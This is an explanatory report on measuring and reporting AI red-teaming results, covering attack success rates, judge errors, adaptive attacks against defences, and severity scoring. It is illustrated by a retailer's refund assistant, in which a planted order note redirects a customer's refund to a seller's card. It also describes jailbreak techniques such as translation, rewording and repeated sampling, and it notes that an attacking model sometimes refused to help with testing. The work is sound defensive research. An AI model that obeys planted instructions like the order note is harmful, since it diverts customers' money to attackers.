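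Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work at Humane Intelligence, argue that developers' own teams are often too uniform to find the harms that users would recognise. That is plausible for bias, since a skilled attacker who doesn't speak the language could miss an insult in a reply. However, a direct comparison on the same system would be needed to show that a broad group finds more than a small expert team.

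### Effort and measured success

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system is completely secure, so defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. If they are right, a success rate means little unless we also know how much effort the attacks took. The US and UK government institutes showed in January 2025 how much difference effort can make. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes their test of an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted hijacking on AgentDojo, a public benchmark.

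The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institutes' red teams then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the benchmark's office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks the teams had set aside, so the rise wasn't just the result of fitting the attack to the test cases. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's simulated banking, travel and messaging settings. An evaluator who had tested the same model with only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

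Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. This was a smaller rise than the repeated-attempt formula predicts, because some tasks were much harder than others. The average gives each task equal weight, although one was sending a harmless email to a stranger and another was stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since a low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high one on the email task.

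The same gap appears when researchers retest published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations mostly used fixed collections of old attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. The researchers instead chose an attack for each defence and adapted it to the defence's responses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and they checked the successes by hand.

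| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompting methods: marking trusted text, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A model trained to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

The most resistant of the four filters tested still let through 71% of adaptive attacks. Knowing how a defence works also helped attackers. Automated attacks on a defence that relies on keeping a check hidden from the attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it.

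These rates are for a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day of rented computing can defeat it. But the attacker's budget matters to the retailer, because nobody will spend a day's computing to get a refund on one kettle. Nasr and colleagues also say that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

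The economic argument weakens once someone shares a working attack, because others can then use it for free. Both Gray Swan's contests and the institutes' test produced reusable attacks. The retailer should therefore consider what it would lose if one skilled attacker found a method and hundreds of others copied it.

The retested defences date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that used a fixed disguise. Most of the successful attacks adapted over several attempts. A test of only fixed attacks could therefore give a newer model an almost perfect score and miss most of its remaining weaknesses.

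Companies' own 2026 results also show progress. On October 7, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About 29 of every 1,000 indirect injections would therefore work. Anthropic said in June that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external injection benchmark. In July, it reported that Opus 5 matched or beat Opus 4.8 across its agent tests, with the largest gains in resisting injections during coding, computer use and web browsing.

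OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate is not comparable with the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest because the attackers, the tasks and the definition of success differed. In the institutes' test, changing the attackers alone moved the rate by 70 percentage points. A system card supports a comparison between two of a company's models if both faced the same attacks with the same effort. To judge the retailer's risk, a reader would also need to know whether anyone had developed new attacks for the newer model and how long they had spent on it.

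### What testers are told to look for

The instructions given to a red team can also change its results. A retailer that asks its team to "make the assistant behave badly" will probably get different findings than if it asks the team to get a refund sent to a card that did not pay for the order. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 respects, including length, how precisely they named the risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Some published reports did not describe the instructions at all.

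The researchers then ran an experiment with automated testers. They started with five sets of instructions given to human testers in real exercises. A language model rewrote each set to target three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy), each at three levels of specificity, which produced 45 sets. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each set and used them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the 20,812 valid results that remained after technical failures.

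| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly, more narrowly, very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied by type of harm, which is not visible in the averages. Naming the harm very specifically lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy but raised it for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a precise request focuses the attacker, which helps unless the model has strong safeguards on that subject or the target is so narrow that the attacker has few ideas to try.

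Feffer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results to compare the influence of the instructions with that of the target model. A typical shift (one standard deviation) in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical shift in the target model multiplied them by about 1.31. From a success rate of 17%, close to the experiment's average, these shifts would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

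That conclusion may not extend beyond these five targets. Three came from Mistral and two from the GLM family, so they probably varied less than the models a buyer could choose from. In Gray Swan's successor contest, the odds of success against the weakest model were about 18 times those against the strongest. This compares extremes rather than typical differences, but it suggests that a wider range of targets could have made the target model look much more important. Three kinds of harm and five models are also a small sample for estimating a typical shift.

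The findings about examples and definitions are weaker than those about the kind of harm, because the researchers did not vary these features independently, so another difference between the five original sets of instructions could explain the results. The main experiment used one fairly small attacking model, open-weight targets and a single judge. Feffer and colleagues repeated it with a frontier model as the attacker and then as a target, and the main patterns held. They did not test human red-teamers, who might ignore instructions that a language model follows closely.

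Despite these limits, the study gives readers of a red-team report a reason to ask for the testers' instructions. If testers found little psychological harm, their instructions may have led them to look for other harms. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them when the full text could help attackers. The retailer could also give two teams different instructions for testing the same assistant and compare their findings, which would cost far less than changing the model.

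### Human and automated testers

Nasr and colleagues directly compared an automated search for attacks with a human contest on a selected group of scenarios and defences. The automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part in the contest as a whole, and a case counted as a success if any of them found an attack. The result shows that people could find attacks the program missed, but not that one tester beats one program or which finds more for the same money.

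The comparison also dates from October 2025, and attacking models have become more capable since then. When Feffer and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with a frontier model, success rates generally rose. A current automated tester might do much better than 69%, so the gap may not be permanent.

Results also depend on which automated tester is used. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, ran three arrangements of an automated tester on the same benchmark of simulated business tasks. Their overall attack success rates against the same agents were 46.2%, 57.3% and 63.2%. A company that used the weakest arrangement instead of the strongest would have measured a success rate 17 percentage points lower, so its product would have looked safer without being improved.

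Part of the gap arose because the testing model sometimes refused to help with the attack. Refusals affected 47.8% of tasks in the weakest arrangement and 13.9% in the strongest. A report that counts those tasks as attacks the product withstood overstates the product's resistance to attack. The retailer should ask a vendor how many of the planned attacks its tool carried out.

CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources. Eighteen could run tests directly, and five only assisted testers, for example by writing prompts. Some tools run a fixed set of attacks with little preparation. Others can test almost anything, but the testers must supply the data and write code. A team without programmers may have to accept whatever threat model the tool's developers chose. At the retailer, a tool built to catch offensive replies could send thousands of messages without checking the payment log.

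CSET found that more than half of the tools that ran tests used an AI model to judge the results, and that none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring. The tools' documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI judges were, although judges can disagree about the same output. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team relied on human specialists. The team uses automation mainly to cover more attacks and to repeat each one often enough to estimate how frequently it works.

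A 2024 exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON combined the two approaches. According to CSET (2024), participants used an automated framework to test a single model against its published documentation, and had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce a failure. A team of judges then reviewed every report by hand over the weekend.

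## Attack success rates in academic studies

Academic researchers evaluate attacks to produce a number that others can compare with their own. They apply one or more attacks to a fixed list of harmful requests, on models they name, and a judge labels the responses. They report an attack success rate, rather than the list of flaws a penetration tester delivers, and use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats older ones.

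Despite its name, the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks. Suppose researchers have $n$ requests and collect up to $K$ responses to each, and $J(q_i, y_{it})$ equals 1 when the judge counts response $t$ to request $i$ as a success. A common definition, set out by Nguyen and colleagues, is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\right]$$

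If a study sends 100 requests 50 times each and counts a request as successful when any attempt succeeds, it reports a 40% success rate even if each of those 40 requests succeeded only once. In that case, only 40 of the 5,000 responses, or 0.8%, were successes.

### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025) that published comparisons of attack success rates often compare measurements of different things. They use clinical trials as an analogy. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years and 40% of those on the old one do, doctors use these figures to estimate what would happen to future patients. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

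They make the underlying quantity explicit with a probabilistic threat model that has three parts. A success criterion $s$ states which responses really count as failures, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes attackers' goals, and a set of conditions $\mathcal{C}$ includes access and resources. Together these determine a true success probability, $\alpha$. For the retailer, $s$ might be "the refund broke the written policy", $\mathcal{D}$ the mix of frauds that dishonest customers attempt, and $\mathcal{C}$ a customer login and twenty messages. An experiment can only approximate $\alpha$, because it uses the judge in place of $s$ and a finite list of prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$.

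Two reported rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first conceptual coherence, which means the two values of $\alpha$ must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means the reported rates must be good estimates of those values. A precise definition isn't enough for a meaningful comparison. Researchers could define a failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but they would learn nothing about safety. Larger samples reduce random error but don't help meet either condition.

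### One response against 392

Their main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported success rates of 89% for its new method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. But Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 generation settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG got one response per request, after 500 steps of optimisation. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison can't show which method is better. The researchers suggest it would have been fairer to score GCG on 392 of the 500 strings it produced during optimisation.

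They then tested whether the settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. For the 13B model, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), while the rate for the best of 49 responses climbed steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which becomes much larger over 49 attempts.

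Repeating a plain request many times can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a very high temperature. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The original study reported only 31% for unaltered requests, but it gave each of them a single attempt. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may resist repetition much better. On any model, though, a fair test of an attack gives the plain request the same number of attempts.

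Changing the number of attempts can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared two on Vicuna-7B, another older open model. One repeatedly rewrote the request, in five searches that could produce 25 responses in total, and the other wrapped it in a science-fiction story and took one response. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the story on 32%. When the researchers limited rewriting to a single search and allowed each attack at most five responses, the story succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also removed four of rewriting's five starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the researchers tested 50 requests and did not repeat the full experiment.

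### Requests that break no rule

Even when two studies count attempts in the same way, their requests may not represent the harm they claim to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. The models answered many of them without any attack, including 80% to 94% of those in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found some that the policies do not forbid under any reasonable interpretation, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

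They compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Most asked whether the model *could* do something, such as produce social media posts for a campaign, without naming the candidate or the issues. Llama 3 responded to the social media request by asking for more details, and it refused the one request that was a clear violation. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban.

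The detailed audit covers only ten requests, and another reader might classify some borderline ones differently. The audit also weakens the 83% result, because that experiment used the same 160 requests and must have counted some harmless answers as successes.

Differences in scores between categories may also reflect how the researchers wrote the requests, since nobody calibrates their difficulty across categories. A model might score worse on "adult content" than on "hate" because the adult requests were milder and easier to answer.

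### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a harmless response as one. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that it catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. A flagged response is either a real success that the judge caught, which happens with probability $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, or a false alarm, which happens with probability $\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. With one response per request, the expected rate is therefore

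$$\text{reported rate} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If a model's true attack success rate is 2%, then 1,000 responses include 20 real successes. A judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of other responses will flag 18 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. The study will report 67 successes, or 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of them will be false alarms.

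With the same judge, a model that never failed would have a measured attack success rate of 5%. If the developer halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from 6.7% to about 5.9%, so a real improvement would look trivial. At a true rate of 50%, the measured rate would be 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. Judge errors therefore matter more for today's best models, which resist most attacks, than they did when attacks usually worked.

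Someone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

When successes are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the reported rate is 6.7% and the false positive rate is 6% instead of 5%, the estimate of $\alpha$ drops from 2% to 0.8%. Measuring the false positive rate precisely enough to distinguish 5% from 6% takes many human labels.

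False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a study that sampled 392 responses to each request and counted a success if any was flagged would report a 98% success rate against a model that never complied.

Comparisons between models go wrong when the judge makes different mistakes on each. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. But it is more likely to flag the second model's responses, so the study reports failure rates of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. They also cite a real case, a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and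 36%, which reversed the order.

### Eight judges on the same responses

Researchers can test how much the choice of judge matters by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues did this in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), after reviewing 76 red-teaming papers. Only five of the papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

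They ran two attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using all 520 AdvBench requests. The first author labelled the 1,040 responses to GCG, one of the two attacks, and found 48 real successes. The table shows results for six of the eight judges. Its first two columns of figures are calculated from the study's counts of missed successes and false alarms across both models.

| Judge | Real successes caught | Other responses wrongly flagged | Reported rate, Llama 2 | Reported rate, Llama 3 |
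|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, five-point scale, no stated criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% |

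The lowest and highest rates, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from two judges scoring the same 520 Llama 3 responses. Llama 2 appears easier to attack under the HarmBench classifier, but Llama 3 does under OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the models. The HarmBench gap was no longer statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, which weakens the evidence for a reversal. Still, a paper that used only one of these judges could easily have reported its result as a finding.

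Each judge's errors had an identifiable cause. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation evaluates the response without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also has no category for misinformation. Some disagreements were about the definition of harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some judges flagged the violence and others classified the story as parody.

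A reported rate can also be right by accident. The GPT-4o judge with the five-point scale missed 16 real successes and counted 16 failures as successes, so its overall rate of 4.6% matched the human annotator's exactly, even though a third of the successes it counted were wrong. Comparing only the totals would not have revealed these errors. Raising the cutoff to the highest score on the scale reduced the same judge's rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

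The human labels reflect one person's judgement. The annotator required a plausible harm for fake news but accepted weapons instructions that would not work, and someone else could reasonably have chosen differently. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, all requests came from one list, and the researchers ran GCG with less computing power than its inventors had used. The results show that judges can disagree this much, but they could disagree more or less on a current model.

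Large differences remained whichever judge was used. The second attack altered the model's internals to suppress refusals, and it succeeded on most requests. All eight judges gave it a higher success rate than GCG on both models, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A reader can therefore trust a gap of that size in an academic study more than a gap of three points.

### When the attack confuses the judge

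Even a very large difference is unreliable if the attack distorts the responses in a way that misleads the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answer back. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, when measured by a judge that only searches for refusal phrases. It was 2.7%, the lowest, when measured by a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The first judge counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they are useless to an attacker.

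*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. The labellers checked only responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with it in 1,437 cases, about 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate but fell to last place after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

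Judges are generally more accurate than the comparison with a coin flip suggests. The researchers labelled only flagged responses, which left out most of the plain refusals that judges usually get right. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and nearly all of those were rejections. But an attack success rate is a count of flagged responses, so low accuracy on them is still a serious problem.

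Reported success rates still vary with the choice of judge, even with newer judging models. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) asked three small models from 2025 and 2026 the same yes-or-no question about whether a response complied. For an improved version of GCG, the reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. Each judge also guided the attack while it ran, so the responses differed and the gap isn't due to judging alone. The researchers also tried a procedure in which a model sees only the response, infers what request it would answer, and compares that with the real request and several decoys. This reduced the gap between judges from 82 points to 12. The new procedure almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but it missed many real successes, so it would tend to make a model look safer than it is. The study didn't test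 larger judges, which might do better at either task.

### Academic and commercial testing compared

Outsiders can find errors in academic studies because the papers describe their methods. Because Huang and colleagues had described both procedures, Chouldechova and colleagues could see that one attack had 392 responses and the other had one. Anyone can calculate the error rates of Wan and colleagues' judges from the counts in their paper. The retailer's penetration-test report usually cannot be checked this way because it does not count the attempts, which are the denominator of a success rate.

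Other researchers can also repeat a published experiment. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks, eight of them from the text of the paper alone. The rebuilt attacks scored between 16 points below and 20 points above the original figures. The differences averaged 5.7 points in size, but because they went in both directions, the mean difference was only 0.26 points. That mean makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the agents got an extra round of repairs only when a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short. Most of the published numbers were still roughly repeatable, but this doesn't show that they were correct. The researchers kept the original judge where they could, so any errors it made in the original experiment could recur in the repeat.

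Replication works best when the original researchers release their code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks both with and without the original code, and the average success rate was 86.3% with it and 66.5% without. Papers often leave out details that matter this much. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security, including papers that used models as security tools. Every paper had at least one of nine common flaws, such as not identifying the exact model version or drawing conclusions about one model from tests on another. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these flaws. Publication lets others check a study, but reviewers had accepted all of these papers with these flaws in them.

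Academic studies give up realism for this openness. Most of those described here tested small, open models, partly for practical reasons. *Coin Flip*, for example, left out commercial models because companies change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. AdvBench contains no refund tool, order records or customer accounts, so a success rate on it is almost no evidence of whether the retailer's assistant will pay the wrong person. Simulated shops such as *TACT-Bench* come closer, but their tools and permissions are still invented.

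A commercial tester attacks the retailer's own assistant, with its real prompt, tools and permissions, and can follow an unexpected weakness from the chat window to the payment service. The tester can often confirm success from a payment log, which makes the argument about judge error nearly irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from most of their criticism, because a tester who only wants to prove that a failure is possible doesn't need a comparable rate. The problems return when the vendor reports a percentage, such as "the assistant resisted 97% of attacks". The retailer should then ask, as it would about a paper, what counted as a success, how many attempts each goal got, who or what judged the responses, and how often that judge was wrong.

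Commercial testers could supply most of this with little extra work. If they logged every attempt, grouped the attempts by goal and recorded whether each one moved money, the retailer could calculate attack success rates for its own product and repeat the attacks after the next model update. Academics would find it harder to adopt commercial practice, because they would need a company willing to let them attack a real application and publish the failures.

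## How findings are graded, reported and fixed

After a penetration test, someone has to decide how serious each finding is, what to change and whether the change worked. Suppose a tester registers as an outside seller and writes in an order's notes that the assistant should refund the order to the seller's card. A second tester, logged in as the customer, asks when the parcel will arrive. The assistant answers the question and also sends the customer's refund to the seller's card.

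### Repeating the attack

The testers restore the order, open a new session and repeat the attack 20 times. It works six times, a success rate of 30% with an exact 95% confidence interval of 12% to 54%. They also run the conversation 20 times with a harmless delivery note in place of the planted one. If refunds still go to the wrong card, the planted note is not the cause.

For each run, the testers save the model version, system prompt, tool settings, full conversation and payment log. *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026), a guide by the consultancy RockCyber, criticises red teams that deliver only screenshots of jailbreaks, because nobody can rerun an attack from a screenshot to check a fix.

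### Scoring the finding with CVSS

Security teams usually grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies version 4.0. An assessor first answers questions about how hard the attack is, such as whether it works over the internet, needs an account or depends on another person's action. Further questions cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the vulnerable system and in others connected to it. A published formula converts the answers into the base score.

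The planted note works over the internet, needs a seller's account and takes effect when a customer asks an ordinary question. It seriously damages integrity because the attacker can redirect money. The 30% success rate is harder to score. FIRST excludes the number of attempts from CVSS's attack complexity field. A separate field, attack requirements, covers attacks an attacker may have to launch several times, such as those that depend on winning a race between two processes. That field has only two values, so an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 200 tries can get the same score.

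An assessor who treats the model's randomness as such a requirement arrives at a score of 5.9, and one who doesn't arrives at 6.9. Both are medium severity. If anyone can open a seller's account without approval, FIRST's rules suggest that the attacker needs no privileges, which raises the second assessor's score to 7.1, or high severity. Such disagreements are normal in software security. At the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, the person who reported a flaw, the project's developers and the security team often score it separately and then agree on a result. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the answers behind it, so readers can see where two assessors differ.

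CVSS also leaves out much of what the retailer cares about. FIRST treats financial losses, the number of affected customers and damage to reputation as outside the scope of CVSS, and expects organisations to weigh them separately. A redirected refund therefore gets the same score whether it was for a mug or a television.

CVSS is a worse fit when the harm comes from what the assistant says. An assistant that insults a customer or gives dangerous advice about a faulty heater may leak no data, alter no records and stay online. The CVSS score is then zero, because there is no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

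### Two scales for AI flaws

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds to the CVSS score according to what the AI agent can do. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. If $B$ is the CVSS base score, the formula is

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10-B)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

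$F$ is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. $T$ reflects how mature the attack is and defaults to 0.97 for a demonstrated attack. $M$ is 1 when defences are weak or absent and falls to 0.67 when they are strong and tested.

The retailer's assistant issues refunds without human approval, acts on ordinary language and behaves unpredictably, so it gets full marks for those three factors. It gets half marks for its tools, use of context, incomplete logs and memory within a session. It gets no marks for the last three factors because it doesn't change identity, work with other agents or modify itself. That makes $F = 5$, which raises a base score of 5.9 to 7.9, rated high.

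The 30% success rate lowers the CVSS score because the attack is unreliable, but it also raises the overall score because OWASP treats unpredictable behaviour as making an agent more dangerous. If the assistant were deterministic and obeyed the note every time, the overall score would be 8.1, so a theft that always succeeds rates almost the same as one that fails 70% of the time. OWASP's view of unpredictability is reasonable for an agent as a whole, but the retailer still needs to see the success rate next to the score.

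AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of harmful text either. With a base score of zero, the formula gives this assistant 4.9 whether it has insulted a customer or given advice that could start a fire. The additions also compress the scale. In OWASP's first six worked examples, CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 become AIVSS scores between 8.9 and 10.0. OWASP tells users never to average the scores and to compare severity bands rather than decimals, but five of those six examples fall in the same band.

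Microsoft uses categories instead of a formula. Microsoft (2023) introduced its classification of AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss impact. As of November 2024, Microsoft rated a prompt injection "critical" if it let an attacker steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything. If the user had to do something, such as click a link, the rating was "important", the next level down. The planted note is therefore "important", because the customer has to ask about the order. If the assistant read new notes overnight and acted on them, the same flaw would be "critical".

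| Scheme | Assumption about the planted note | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | Approved sellers only; randomness counts as an attack requirement | 5.9, medium |
| CVSS 4.0 | Approved sellers only; randomness does not count | 6.9, medium |
| CVSS 4.0 | Anyone can become a seller; randomness does not count | 7.1, high |
| AIVSS 0.8 | As in the first row, with no effective defence | 7.9, high |
| Microsoft | A customer has to ask about the order | Important |
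| Microsoft | The assistant reads notes unprompted | Critical |

Microsoft doesn't treat extraction of the system prompt as a vulnerability. It assesses harmful content separately, under its responsible AI principles, which avoids rating an insult and a theft on the same scale. However, the prompt-injection categories fit poorly when a customer persuades the assistant to give an improper refund on the customer's own order, because no other user is involved.

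Readers can infer little about an attack's severity from its name. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scored eight prompt-injection attacks with an older OWASP method and rated two medium, four high and two critical.

### Writing it up

The tester's report has to let an engineer repeat the attack and a manager decide what to do about it. For *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 AI red-teaming practitioners for CSET and presented the results at DEF CON in 2026. The practitioners agreed that reports should contain the threat model, details of the method, the harms that testing produced and information that helps someone fix them. Seventeen interviews can't show how common these views are, and readers may want different things in a report than the practitioners who write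 it.

Kaur's reporting template, by contrast, is for a test that found nothing. It has 22 fields, including the exact number of independent trials, the number of failures and how often the same procedure finds the flaw in a system known to have it. The retailer needs both kinds of information, because a typical report describes a few failures and implies that everything else passed.

The software company Akka's public documentation for an automated red-team tool includes a sample report on a test of a refund agent, "refund-agent-safety". The table compares the report's opening and closing blocks with the practitioners' list and the closest fields in Kaur's template.

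| Practitioners' item | Closest fields in Kaur's template | Akka's opening and closing blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Category of harm and the threat model behind it | Name of the experiment |
| Method | Type of procedure, what counts as a trial, number of trials | Run, version of the target, number of attempts |
| Harms produced | Number of failures, upper bound on the rate | Pointers to signed evidence and transcripts |
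| Help with repair | Success of reworded and unfamiliar attacks | Transcripts that an engineer can study |

This sample is better than a bare list of findings because it records the target's version and the number of attempts. But the attempts satisfy Kaur's template only if they are independent. The tool also omits any of its ten possible panels that would be empty and renumbers the rest, so a reader of the printed report may not notice that one is missing. Stating "tested, nothing found" would be more useful.

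Large AI companies don't do much better. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents included the information needed to correct for similarity between prompts.

Automated tools make it easy to document individual failures in detail. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a report format that gives the total number of conversations and, for each finding, the turns that prove it. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) attaches the attack settings, a severity level and a link to the full history. But its evidence is the attacker's best prompt, which shows the worst result the tester achieved, not how often an attack worked.

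The retailer should settle these matters before testing starts, because the number of attempts is hard to reconstruct if nobody counted them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) observes that conventional cyber red teams agree on reporting requirements with their host in advance, while AI red teams often have no explicit way to hold either side to account.

### Repair and retest

The retailer's quickest fix is a filter that rejects order notes mentioning refunds or card numbers. The retailer could also add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions in notes. Either might stop the reported attack, but the seller could then write "return the buyer's money to the merchant account", switch to another language or put the instruction in a product description.

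Kaur distinguishes between a model that refuses particular wordings and one that avoids the harm whatever the wording. Published attacks have bypassed refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in role play. Kaur therefore recommends reporting how consistently a model resists reworded attacks, and how much more often unfamiliar attacks succeed than known ones.

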